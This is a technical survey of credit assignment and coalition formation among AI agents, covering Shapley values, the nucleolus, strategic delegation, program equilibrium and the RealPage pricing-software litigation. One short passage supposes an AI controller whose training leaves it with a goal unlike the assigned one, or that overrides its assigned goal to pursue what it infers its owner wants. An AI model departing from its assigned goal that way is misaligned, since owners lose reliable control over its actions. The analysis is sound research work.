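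In one test, eight predators hunted eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Two predators that caught a prey together earned 10, and a predator that tried alone was penalized. SHAQ learned the task at every penalty tested, while two other methods, QMIX and QPLEX, did clearly worse when the penalty was 2. The credits SHAQ learned looked sensible, with the highest going to predators making a catch. Two predators making a catch received 4.29 and 4.06, two that were beside a prey but didn't try to catch it received 3.29 and 3.12, and two that were far away received 2.47 and 2.84. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where a team of learning agents fights an army run by the game's own program, SHAQ beat seven other methods on all but one of the harder maps shown.

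### Does the theory need convexity?

Wang, Gu and colleagues also prove that the Markov Shapley value is in the core. The proof requires convexity, which means that an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. However, the condition they state is only superadditivity, a weaker property that concerns mergers of coalitions with no members in common.

The delivery fleet is superadditive but not convex, because a loader adds 66 to the driver alone and only 24 once the other loader is there. Its Shapley value is still in the core, but that depends on the numbers. Suppose the driver with one loader earns 84 instead of 66. The game is still superadditive, but its Shapley value is now 58 for the driver and 16 for each loader. The driver and one loader receive 74 together, so they would gain 10 by leaving. The nucleolus gives the driver 84 and each loader 3,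 so the same pair would receive 87 and would not gain by leaving.

More generally, let the driver with one loader earn w, and keep the total for all three at 90.

| Property | Holds for w up to |
|---|---|
| The game is convex | 45 |
| Equal division is in the core | 60 |
| The Shapley value is in the core | 72 |
| The nucleolus is in the core | 90 |

Convexity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a stable Shapley value. It is also a demanding condition for real teams because it rules out members that can substitute for one another.

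SHAQ may not even produce Shapley values. Its derivation gives all agents equal credit whenever they all take their best actions, and the trained StarCraft agents did receive almost identical credits in that case. In the delivery fleet, equal credit would mean 30 each, the only one of the three divisions that a pair would reject. This doesn't make SHAQ a bad training method, but the experiments can't support the claim about stability. StarCraft units can't leave their army, and the program never observes what a smaller group would earn by itself.

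*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley's properties to teams in which the program controls only some members. It turns the requirement that shares add up to the whole reward into a training rule, under which each agent's reward is the team's reward minus the part that its teammates' values already account for. For example, if the team receives a reward of 10 while the agent's only teammate sees its expected future reward fall from 20 to 15, then, without discounting, the teammate accounts for 5 and the agent is credited with the other 5. Adding such rules to two existing methods helped agents learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar teammates. In some cases, a version without the requirement did even better, which fits the view that training signals don't have to add up to the team's reward.

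### Nucleolus Q-learning and credit for coalitions

*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the nucleolus instead. One network estimates what each coalition could achieve, and others learn the agents' values. The training objective includes the largest excess, with a weight that changes during training. The coalitions are groups of agents that happen to attack the same enemy, and the agents regroup as the battle goes on. All the agents belong to one army and don't compete with each other.

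The table shows approximate final win rates on six StarCraft maps. In 5m_vs_6m, for example, five marines fight six. QMIX combines the agents' values through a network instead of adding them, and OW-QMIX is a weighted version of QMIX.

| Map | Nucleolus | SHAQ | VDN | QMIX | OW-QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 100% | 45% | 85% | 80% | Just under 100% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 100% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
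| 3s_vs_5z | 100% | Up to 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 100% | 70% | Up to 40% | 100% | Up to 40% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 80% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| corridor | Over 90% | Up to 20% | 80% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |

In a predator-prey game, the nucleolus method learned quickly, but QMIX ended up slightly ahead.

The results of these comparisons depend heavily on who runs them. SHAQ came last on the 3s_vs_5z map here, but it beat both VDN and QMIX on that map in the paper that introduced it. Different implementations and settings could easily explain the reversal, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

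The method is also only loosely linked to the nucleolus. It tries to reduce only the largest excess, whereas the nucleolus also minimizes the second largest, then the third, and so on. Li and colleagues assume, without proof, that their extension to changing states keeps the nucleolus's stability. The published objective also adds the weighted excess, whereas a penalty would be subtracted. This may be a misprint, but as written, the objective encourages the dissatisfaction that the method is supposed to reduce.

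Ji and colleagues take their credits from a relaxed version of the core. For a coalition C, they estimate how much the team's expected reward would change if C's members took the actions they just tried and everyone else kept to the current policy. Call this A_C. The agents' credits must add up to the figure for the whole team, and each coalition's credits must add up to at least A_C − ε. The program makes ε as small as it can, with a preference for credits that are not too unequal. Some slack is necessary because the exact core may be empty. In the example with two new actions, the smallest ε is 2.5, and the credits are 2.5 and −7.5. The good action now gets encouragement even though the team did badly. (The Shapley value gives the same two numbers in this case.)

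The number of coalitions doubles with each extra agent, so the program checks only a sample. Ji and colleagues prove that the sample needed to satisfy a given share of all coalitions, with a given confidence, grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In most experiments, though, they used about half of all coalitions, a number that still doubles with each extra agent. They compared their method with MAPPO and HAPPO, which give every agent the same signal. Their method generally did better in matrix games, simulated robot tasks, StarCraft and football, although HAPPO was slightly better on one robot task. These results favour separate credits over a common signal, but they don't show whether core-based credits are better than Shapley credits.

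### When the outsiders can regroup

The Shapley value is calculated from a single worth for each coalition. If a coalition's worth depends on how the outsiders group themselves, an agent's contribution depends on where it would go if it left. Skibski and colleagues imagine all the agents at a meeting point, leaving one at a time in random order. Each joins a group outside or starts a new one, with fixed probabilities, and receives the amount by which its departure lowers the worth of those still at the meeting point. For every choice of these probabilities, exactly one value has Shapley's four properties, provided that "adds nothing" is defined using the same probabilities.

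With three equal-cost sellers in the example market, every version of the Shapley value gives each seller 12, because the sellers are interchangeable. Each gets 12 even if a seller could earn 16 by leaving, in which case the core is empty. The Shapley value thus always provides a division, even when no division is stable.

When costs are unequal, the versions give different divisions. In the market where two sellers have unit costs 3 higher than the third's, all three together earn 36. If sellers that leave always stay separate, the low-cost seller receives 25 and the others 5.5 each. If sellers that leave always band together, the low-cost seller receives 26 and the others 5 each. The difference is small here, but the four properties don't determine which division is right. As with the core, choosing one requires an assumption about what the outsiders would do.

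### Members that choose their own effort

So far, we have assumed that members carry out the group policy regardless of what they are paid. If they can choose how hard to work, the way the reward is divided also affects the size of the total reward. An AI agent's effort might be computing time that its owner pays for.

Suppose each of three members chooses an effort e, which costs it e²/2 and adds 6e to the coalition's reward. The coalition does best when each member chooses an effort of 6, because at that point the cost of slightly more effort equals the reward it adds. The reward is then 108, and if the members share it equally, each has 18 left after its costs. But under equal division, a member receives only a third of what its effort adds, or 2 per unit, so it chooses an effort of 2. The reward falls to 36, and each member is left with 10. With n members, each receives 1/n of what its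 effort adds, so shirking gets worse as the coalition grows.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed that changing the shares can't solve this if only the total reward is observable and the members always divide all of it. Each member would have to receive the full value of its last unit of effort, but the shares can't add up to more than the whole. His solution was an outsider who makes up the difference. In the example, an owner could pay each member the coalition's entire reward minus 72. Each member then gains 6 for every unit of effort and chooses 6, and the three payments of 36 use up the reward of 108 exactly. If one member cuts its effort by 1, the reward falls to 102 and each payment to 30, which leaves the owner with 12. Because the owner profits when the team falls short, the members would have to trust it not to cause a shortfall.

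Good credit assignment can also help. In the example, if the coalition can observe each member's contribution, the Shapley value gives a member 6 for each unit of its effort, and nobody shirks. This works because the coalition's output is the sum of its members' separate contributions. If two members are productive only together, the Shapley value gives each of them half of what they produce, so each again receives only half of what its extra effort adds.

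### Sharing rules in contests between groups

When groups compete, less effort can be better for everyone. Shmuel Nitzan studied this in 1991 with a model in which the winning group divides a prize partly equally and partly in proportion to each member's effort. Suppose two groups of two compete for a prize worth 16. Each unit of effort costs 1, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, as in Ray's model of conflict.

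| How both groups operate | Total effort | Average reward per member, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4 | 3 |
| A controller sets effort to maximise its group's reward | 8 | 2 |
| Half the prize equally, half by effort | 8 | 2 |
| Division by effort | 12 | 1 |

Effort only moves the prize from one group to the other, so from the members' joint point of view all effort is wasted. Dividing the prize equally encourages shirking, which reduces the waste. Dividing it by effort makes teammates compete with each other as well as with their rivals, and total effort is the same as if all four agents were competing alone.

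However, the choice of sharing rule is another prisoner's dilemma, so neither group can rely on equal division. If one group switches to division by effort and the other doesn't, the first spends 8 and the second gives up. Each member of the first group then gets 4, and the members of the second get nothing. If both groups switch, everyone gets 1.

### What a controller solves and what it leaves

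A controller that fixes its members' actions removes shirking, because the members no longer choose their effort and their shares can't influence it. In the team with efforts of 6, the controller can order that effort and divide the 108 equally. In a contest, however, ending the shirking in both groups leaves all the members worse off, as the table shows. The controller also has to control the effort itself, because shirking returns if an owner can quietly give its agent less computing time.

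Members still have an incentive to leave, because a controller can fix an agent's actions only while the agent belongs to the coalition. The delivery fleet's dispatcher earns 90 however it divides the money. But if it pays each agent 30 and the owners can withdraw their agents, the driver and one loader will leave, and the remaining loader will earn nothing.

As with mediators, checking members one at a time isn't enough. *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes a network in which AI agents with different owners form temporary coalitions for tasks such as medical diagnosis. A coalition is feasible if the reward can cover each participant's costs of effort and communication. Yang and Zhu assume that a participant would earn nothing elsewhere, and leave competing tasks to future work. Equal division in the delivery fleet passes this test, since 30 is more than 0, but it no longer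 holds the coalition together once two agents can leave as a pair.

A designer who wants to prevent this has to estimate what each subgroup could earn on its own, and the estimates will contain errors. Under the Shapley value, the driver and one loader receive 5 more than they could earn by leaving, so underestimating their outside earnings by 6 would be enough to break up the fleet. Under the nucleolus, every subgroup receives at least 12 more than it could earn by leaving, the largest margin that any division can guarantee.

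## Can a group gain by giving its controller a goal other than its members' reward?

A group with rivals can sometimes gain by giving its controller a goal other than its members' reward, because the rivals respond to what they expect the controller to do, and that depends on its goal. Economists call this strategic delegation. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987), and Sklivas (*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, 1987) studied it in firms whose owners choose how to reward their managers. The underlying idea is older. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Thomas Schelling with the point that a player can do better by committing in advance, for example by sending an agent with an irreversible instruction.

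### Aggressive goals when groups choose quantities

An honest controller maximises its members' true reward. In the example market, two groups with honest controllers each sell 4 units and earn 16. Group A would earn 18 if it could commit to selling 6, but, as noted earlier, an honest controller wouldn't stick to that amount.

Now suppose A's owner tells the controller to act as though its unit cost were 3 lower than it is. The controller maximises q_A × (15 − q_A − q_B), so its best reply is (15 − q_B)/2, while B's is still (12 − q_A)/2. The only quantities that satisfy both are 6 for A and 3 for B. The true net price is 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. The promise to sell 6 is now self-enforcing, because selling 6 maximises the controller's assigned goal when B sells 3.

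B's owner can do the same. Let s_A and s_B be the amounts by which the two controllers understate their costs. Solving the two best replies gives

q_A = (12 + 2s_A − s_B)/3, with a net price of (12 − s_A − s_B)/3.

A's true reward is the number of units it sells times its net price. This is highest at s_A = 3 − s_B/4, so A's best distortion against an honest rival (s_B = 0) is 3. If each owner chooses the best distortion given the other's, both choose 2.4. Each group then sells 4.8 units at a net price of 2.4 and earns 11.52.

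| | B's controller is honest | B's controller understates cost by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A's controller is honest | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| A's controller understates cost by 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by distorting its controller's goal, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither did. Buyers benefit because the net price falls from 4 to 2.4.

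An owner can get this effect without stating a false cost. If each unit really costs 4, a controller that maximises 40% of profit plus 60% of revenue behaves as though each unit cost 2.4 less. A sales platform paid a share of revenue can help its sellers for the same reason. Against an honest rival, the platform's group earns 17.78 before the fee, compared with 16 under an honest controller, though a fee above 4% of revenue would cancel the gain. If the rival group also hires such a platform, each group earns only 7.11 before fees.

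Strategic goals can also make a merger profitable. With honest goals, two of three separate sellers lose by merging, since their combined reward falls from 18 to 16. If all three sellers instead distort their goals as well as they can, each earns 4.32. If two of them then merge and both sides choose new goals, each side earns 11.52, which is 2.88 more than the merging pair earned separately. Strategic goals also make leaving a coalition of all three less attractive. A seller that expects the other two to stay together would get 11.52 by leaving, which is less than an equal share of 12. The δ-core, which was empty with honest goals, now contains the equal division.

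### Soft goals when groups set prices

The direction reverses if the groups set prices. Suppose two groups sell similar goods, with prices measured above unit cost. Each group sells 4 units plus the rival's price minus its own, so buyers move to the cheaper seller but total sales stay at 8. If the rival charges p_rival, a group's best reply is to charge (4 + p_rival)/2. With honest controllers, both groups charge 4 above cost, sell 4 units and earn 16, as before.

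| Controllers' goals | Prices of A, B | Sales of A, B | True rewards of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| A acts as though its cost were 3 lower | 2, 3 | 5, 3 | 10, 9 |
| A acts as though its cost were 3 higher | 6, 5 | 3, 5 | 18, 25 |
| Both act as though their costs were 4 higher | 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 32, 32 |

When groups choose quantities, a rival's best reply to an aggressive controller's higher sales is to sell less. When they set prices, the rival's best reply to a lower price is to cut its own, so A's owner wants a controller that is reluctant to compete. The rival gains more from this than A does (25 against 18), and if both owners choose their best distortion, both groups earn twice as much as with honest controllers. Buyers lose under price competition. Sklivas found the same pattern in an oligopoly with managers, where strategic incentives bring quantity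 competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

The increase is this large partly because buyers are assumed never to give up. If high prices drove some buyers out of the market, the groups would stop well short of 8. But the sign of the best distortion would stay the same, and an owner that gets the sign wrong substantially harms its own group (second row).

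### Does the rival know the goal?

Strategic delegation works only if the rival knows the controller's goal, the owner can't secretly change it, and the controller follows it. Suppose B can't see A's instructions but believes that A's controller understates its cost by 3, so B sells 3. A's owner can then secretly switch the controller back to the true cost, sell 4.5 and earn 20.25. B can work this out, so it won't believe that A's controller understates its cost. The only equilibrium is for each to sell 4, as they would without delegation.

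In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) argued that unobservable contracts can't serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. But Katz also showed that these conditions typically fail, and that terms meant only to motivate the agent or to share risk can then commit it as a side effect. For example, an owner who can't check a platform's cost accounts may have to pay it by revenue. Even without seeing the contract, a rival that knows this can expect the platform to sell aggressively.

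Of the three conditions, following the goal looks like the easiest for an AI controller to meet, since a program has no salary or career to protect. Training can still leave the controller with a somewhat different goal from the intended one, which is the accidental misalignment that Sourbut and colleagues measure. The quantity example allows some error, because against an honest rival any distortion between 0 and 6 leaves the group with more than 16. A more capable controller might be harder to commit to its assigned goal. A language model told to pretend that costs are lower could infer that its owner really wants profit, and sell 4.5.

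Making the goal visible is harder. An owner can publish a program, which no firm can do with a manager's intentions, but publishing the weights of a neural network doesn't reveal its goal in readable form. The rival also has to check that the published program is the one making the decisions. However, a rival may not need to see the goal if it can learn from the controller's conduct. Suppose both groups start by selling 4 and take turns giving their best replies, with A's controller understating its cost by 3 and B observing only how much A sells. A sells 5.5, B cuts back to 3.25, A goes to 5.875, B goes to 3.06, and their sales continue towards 6 and 3.

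This approach works only if the goal stays fixed for longer than the rival takes to adapt, which is probably the hardest of the three conditions to meet. An owner can replace software overnight at almost no cost. Once B has settled at 3, A can switch to maximizing its members' reward and earn 20.25 until B adapts. A third party could hold the program and refuse all changes, but then A couldn't correct it when demand or costs changed.

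### Controllers that read each other's programs

In the quantity game, two groups that sold 3 units each would earn 18 apiece, compared with the 11.52 they earn with distorted goals. To get there, each controller has to make its own restraint conditional on the other's. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes a widespread intuition about how this might work in a prisoner's dilemma. If players can see each other's strategies before they act, each can cooperate on condition that the other is also a conditional cooperator. But these conditions are circular, so they are consistent with both players cooperating and also with both defecting.

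Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, from 2004, gets around this by having each side submit a program that receives the other program's text as input. Suppose both groups submit the same program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, sell 3. Otherwise, sell 4." Comparing two texts involves no circularity, so both groups sell 3 and earn 18. A group that submits any other program faces a rival selling 4 and earns at most 16, so neither group gains by changing its program.

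Requiring identical text makes cooperation fragile, because a stray space in one program would end it even if the two programs always behaved alike. Caspar Oesterheld suggested in 2019 that each program could instead cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy what it does. Because of that small probability, the chain of simulations within simulations eventually ends with a program that cooperates.

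Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, replaced programs with more abstract commitment devices. A device can be thought of as a table that gives an action for each device the other player might choose, so any two devices together determine both players' actions. They proved that in two-player games, voluntary commitments of this kind can achieve, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of rewards that gives each player at least as much as it can secure against a hostile opponent. The players need no mediator to act for them, but each device must be able to identify the other correctly.

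This is more than two groups need to cooperate. Suppose the programs include the instruction "otherwise, sell 12". A group that deviates then earns nothing, so almost any division of the total reward of 36 becomes an equilibrium. For example, both groups could submit a text under which A sells 5 and B sells 1, for rewards of 30 and 6. The α assumption allowed the same divisions for two sellers, but here the programs carry out the threat automatically.

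The groups still have to choose the same equilibrium. If A submits the program for profits of 30 and 6 while B submits the one for 18 each, each program sells 12 because the texts differ. The net price falls to −12 and each group loses 144. The folk theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but it doesn't give the two owners a way to pick one.

### Improving the outcome without choosing an equilibrium

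Suppose each controller can either insist on selling 5 and leaving its rival 1, or accept whatever the rival proposes. If both accept, they sell 3 each. If both insist, both flood the market with 12.

| | B insists | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | −144, −144 | 30, 6 |
| A accepts | 6, 30 | 18, 18 |

This game is a form of Chicken and has three equilibria. In two of them, one side insists and the other accepts. In the third, each side insists with probability 2/27, or about 7%, and earns 17.11 on average. The owners may not know which equilibrium their controllers will reach.

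Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement as a way to help both owners without settling that question. Here, the owners could agree that if both controllers insist, each will sell 4 instead of 12, so that a clash gives each group 16. This agreement alone would change the controllers' choices. Insisting would now beat accepting whether the rival accepted (30 against 18) or insisted (16 against 6), so both would always insist and get 16. A group that would otherwise have got 30 or 18 would be worse off. The owners therefore also tell their controllers to go on treating a clash as a loss of 144. The controllers then choose as they would have without the agreement, so no group does worse in any outcome, and both gain 160 whenever they clash. In the third equilibrium, the average reward rises from 17.11 to 17.99.

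As in the earlier examples, the controllers have a goal that differs from their members' true reward. But here each owner can accept the distorted goal of the other's controller, because this can't do any harm.

The argument needs an assumption about how controllers play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states one version: if two games differ only in their labels, and neither contains an action that is always worse than another, players will play them the same way apart from the labels. The assumption links each possible outcome of the old game to one or more outcomes of the new one. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if no link makes any player worse off and at least one possible outcome is certain to improve. The assumption could fail if controllers know that a clash isn't really harmful and let that affect how hard they bargain.

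*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other. Each program starts from the outcome the two sides' default programs would have produced. If that outcome is inefficient, the programs replace it with one that is better for both, a step the paper calls renegotiation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* requires less transparency between players, because it relies on commitments that others can check afterwards.

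Part of the selection problem remains, because the owners must still agree on what replaces the clash. They could choose 16 each, 18 each, or 24 for one and 12 for the other. Both prefer any of these to −144, but they disagree about which is best, and failing to agree would leave them with the original clash. The method also leaves many pairs of games unranked. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who decides whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better for them can depend on how they would play Chicken, so neither option is necessarily a safe improvement on the other.

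### One pricing program for rival sellers

Rival sellers can also let the same outside provider set their prices. In the price example, a provider that charged 8 for both groups would double their rewards. But a provider might not do this, because it wants to sell subscriptions. The economist Joseph Harrington modelled such a provider in 2022. In his model, the provider designs software that lets sellers adjust their prices to changes in demand. It designs the software to maximise its own profit, knowing that each seller will decide for itself whether to subscribe.

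The price example shows what limits the provider. Suppose its software charges p for every subscriber. If both groups subscribe, each earns 4p. A group that refuses can charge its best reply, (4 + p)/2, and earn the square of that. The gain from subscribing is therefore

4p − ((4 + p)/2)² = −(p − 4)²/4,

which is zero at the competitive price of 4 and negative at any other. At a price of 8, for instance, a subscriber earns 32 and a group that refuses earns 36 by charging 6. High prices make the software more valuable to stay out of than to buy. What sellers will pay for is its ability to respond to demand, and Harrington found that the provider makes prices respond more strongly than competing sellers would. The software doesn't make the market less competitive in his model, but the larger swings raise sellers' profits and harm buyers.

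This restraint disappears if the sellers decide together. Each compares the 32 it would earn if both subscribed with the 16 it would earn if neither did, and would pay up to 16 for software that sets a price of 8. The same happens without any agreement if the software, much like a mediator, sets a price of 8 only while both subscribe and returns to 4 when one leaves. The effect of shared software on prices therefore depends on how sellers adopt it and how it responds to those that don't.

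### The RealPage cases

The best-known dispute over shared pricing software concerns RealPage, the largest provider of commercial software for setting apartment rents in the United States. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used landlords' confidential data, including signed leases, renewals and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to competing landlords. The government alleged that the landlords broke antitrust law by sharing this data and by agreeing to use software that aligned their pricing. According to the complaint, the products also had "guardrails" that overrode the ordinary model in ways that tended to push rents up. A rule that resists price cuts works much like the soft goals in the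 price example.

RealPage and the government proposed a settlement in November 2025, with these main terms:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on other confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations. Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own.
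- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that RealPage consented to it without a trial, finding of fact or admission, so the settlement doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

The limits on data wouldn't by themselves rule out high prices. In the price example, two groups charge 8 without exchanging confidential information, because their controllers have soft goals. The right to reject recommendations addresses high prices more directly, since a group whose rival charges 8 gains 4 by overriding its software and charging 6. But this right helps renters only if landlords use it. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) raised a related concern when it asked the government how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The government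 received eight public comments and stood by the settlement (Federal Register, *Response to Public Comments*, 2026).

Later settlements with landlords also deal with adoption. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes terms that bar Pinnacle, a large apartment manager, from agreeing with competitors to use a particular pricing product. Such an agreement would let a provider charge 8 in the example. Pinnacle must also let the government inspect the code of its own pricing software, which rivals still could not examine.

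The litigation continues. The Justice Department's July 2026 *Proposed Final Judgment* for another landlord, Willow Bridge, still refers to the court's entry of the RealPage judgment as a future event, although RealPage has to follow the terms in the meantime. A group of states has told the same court that the federal settlement doesn't resolve their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Renters sued separately in Tennessee, where the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The judge in the District of Columbia's case has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

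## Which coalitions form, and when do they break up?

Owners who put their agents under a common controller may lose by doing so. In the three-seller market, two sellers that merge earn 16 together, down from 18, while the seller that stays out earns 16, up from 9. Economists now call this consequence of Cournot's model the merger paradox, and *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) drew attention to it.

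### Why merging can lose money

All controllers in this market sell the same quantity, so each gets an equal share of the total reward. Before the merger, the two sellers together get two-thirds of 27, which is 18. Afterwards, they get half of 32, which is 16. The merger increases the total reward, but the two sellers get less because they now receive one share instead of two.

The pair would gain 2.25 by merging if the outsider kept selling 3 units, but the outsider responds by raising its sales to 4, so the pair loses 2.

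Larger mergers can pay. If m of n sellers merge, their combined reward changes from m × 144/(n + 1)² to 144/(n − m + 2)², so they gain if

(n + 1)² > m(n − m + 2)².

| Sellers in the market | Smallest merger that pays | Share of all sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 92 | 92% |

According to Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, Salant and colleagues showed that a merger is profitable only if it includes at least four fifths of the sellers. With five sellers, for example, a merger of four exactly breaks even.

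Fairly small cost savings can reverse the result. If merging lowers the pair's unit cost by c, the pair sells (12 + 2c)/3 units and earns the square of that number, which is more than 18 once c exceeds about 0.36. If c is 1, the pair earns 21.8 and the outsider 13.4. The outsider does worse than before the merger only if c is above 3. Two sellers also gain by sharing a controller if each controller costs more than 2 to run, even if their unit costs stay the same.

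The paradox also depends on sellers choosing quantities. Suppose three sellers set prices instead, as in the previous section, and each sells 4 units plus the average of its rivals' prices minus its own price. When all three act separately, each charges 4 above cost and earns 16. If two of them merge, their controller charges 6.67 above cost, and the outsider responds by raising its price to 5.33 above cost. The pair's combined reward rises from 32 to 44.4, because the outsider's response now helps the pair. The outsider still earns more than either member of the pair, 28.4 compared with 22.2.

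### Staying out while others cooperate

In both versions of the market, a seller would rather have the others merge without it. Bloch models what happens when sellers can commit to staying out. The sellers move in a fixed order, and the first proposes a coalition that includes itself. The other sellers in the proposed coalition then answer in turn. If all accept, the coalition forms and its members leave the game for good. If one refuses, that seller makes the next proposal. Members share a coalition's reward by a fixed rule, and in the market they share it equally.

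When all sellers are alike, this game usually reduces to a simpler one in which each proposer chooses only the size of its coalition. This works if members of earlier coalitions get more than members of later ones, because then nobody gains by refusing an offer and waiting.

The game can be solved backwards. The table shows the choice facing the next of six sellers after some have stayed out. The last column accounts for what the remaining sellers will do. Coalitions of other sizes never yield more than the higher of the two rewards shown.

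| Sellers already out | Reward per member if all the rest join | Reward from staying out too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.94 |

If two sellers stay out, the other four do better separately, so no coalition forms and all six earn 2.94. The second seller foresees this and joins, because it earns 3.2 in a coalition of five and only 2.94 without one. The first seller can therefore stay out safely, and it earns 16 while the others earn 3.2 each. If a single controller had run all six, each would have earned 6.

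Bloch proves that in larger markets, too, sellers stay out until those left form the smallest profitable coalition. With 100 sellers, eight stay out and earn 1.44 each, while the 92 members earn about 0.016 each, only slightly more than the 0.014 they would earn without a coalition. With three or four sellers, everyone joins, because if one stayed out, the rest would separate.

The result depends more on commitment than on equal division. After the first of six sellers has left, the other five could offer it 17 to come back and still have 3.8 each, but Bloch's rules don't allow this. In Ray and Vohra's 1999 model, the division and the coalition structure emerge together. But flexible shares alone wouldn't bring all six together. As long as nobody has left, any seller offered less than 16 can refuse, leave first and earn 16, and 36 isn't enough to pay six sellers 16 each.

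Porteiro, Pérez-Castrillo and Macho-Stadler, in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions through Bilateral Agreements*, reach a different conclusion for the same kind of market. In their model, two coalitions at a time can agree to merge, and all firms end up in one coalition if there are enough of them and they are patient enough. Patience matters because most mergers lose money at first. If six sellers merge this way, each of the first four mergers lowers the merging groups' combined profit by around 2. Only the last merger raises it immediately, from 32 to 36.

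Which of these models fits AI agents depends on how firmly an owner can commit to staying out. An owner that can connect its agent to the common controller at any time hasn't committed, and the others may do better to wait for it or make it an offer. An owner that has built its own system, or signed a long contract with a rival provider, is closer to Bloch's first seller.

### Tests of stability

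Bloch specifies who moves when. Another approach is to leave the procedure open, take a coalition structure as given and check whether anyone would want to change it. The answer depends on who can make a change and how they expect the others to react.

Hart and Kurz's γ and δ assumptions, described earlier as ways of valuing a coalition, also give two such tests. In both, any group of agents may regroup, and it expects the coalitions it leaves to dissolve (γ) or to stay together (δ). Bloch objects that these tests simply assume a reaction and consider only the immediate one, and that sometimes no structure passes them.

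In Ray and Vohra's 1997 model of equilibrium binding agreements, coalitions can split but not merge. A group considering leaving compares its present reward with what it would get once any further splits had ended. Farsighted stability, an idea that goes back to John Harsanyi and that Michael Chwe developed in 1994, also applies this foresight to mergers. Agents may accept a temporary loss if they expect later moves to leave them better off.

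Hedonic games are a simpler model, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. A coalition structure is Nash-stable if no single agent would prefer to move to another existing coalition or to be alone. It is individually stable if every move that an agent would prefer would hurt a member of the coalition it wants to join. It is core-stable if no group of agents would all prefer to form a coalition of their own.

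With three sellers and equal sharing, each earns 9 if all are separate, 12 if all are together and 8 in a pair, whose outsider earns 16. The tests disagree about which of these structures is stable. (For Nash stability and the merge-and-split rules, the table calculates the rewards on the assumption that sellers not involved in a move stay as they are.)

| Test | Who can move | What they expect | Stable structures |
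|---|---|---|---|
| γ | Any group | Coalitions they leave will dissolve | All together |
| δ | Any group | Coalitions they leave will stay together | None |
| Binding agreements | Part of a coalition, by leaving | Further break-ups | All together; all separate |
| Farsighted stability | Any group | Further break-ups and mergers | All together |
| Merge and split, any number at once | Whole coalitions, by merging or splitting | No reaction | All together |
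| Merge in pairs only, split if a member is a burden | Two coalitions, or one with such a member | No reaction | All together; all separate |
| Nash stability | One agent | No reaction | All separate |

A pair with an outsider is unstable under every test. The tests differ mainly on whether one seller would leave a coalition of all three, where it gets 12. Under δ and Nash stability it would leave, because it expects 16, but under γ it would stay, because it expects only 9. A farsighted seller would gain nothing by leaving, because it expects the other two to separate and then all three to merge again, which would return it to 12.

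The tests also differ on whether separate sellers can merge. Nash stability covers only one move at a time, and the first seller to join another would have its reward fall from 9 to 8. All three would gain by joining at once, but no single seller can make that happen. Binding agreements don't allow mergers at all.

With six sellers, Bloch's outcome is a coalition of five and one seller alone. It passes the γ test, because a seller that left the coalition would expect it to dissolve and would earn 2.94 instead of 3.2. The outcome fails the δ test, because that seller would expect the other four to stay together and would earn 9. A single coalition of all six also passes the γ test, so the test doesn't determine which of the two will form. Bloch's game selects the coalition of five because it specifies the order of moves.

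### Merging and splitting step by step

A designer may want a way to find a stable structure as well as recognise one. Apt and Witzel (2007), in *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation*, study two rules. Any number of coalitions may merge if the result is better by some chosen standard, such as the total reward of the agents involved, and any coalition may split if that is better by the same standard.

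Apt and Witzel prove that such a process always ends. Each step produces a better structure by the chosen standard, so no structure can recur, and there are only finitely many of them. They also give a condition under which every sequence of steps ends in the same structure. Roughly, splitting any part of a final coalition must make things worse, and so must forming any group with members from several final coalitions.

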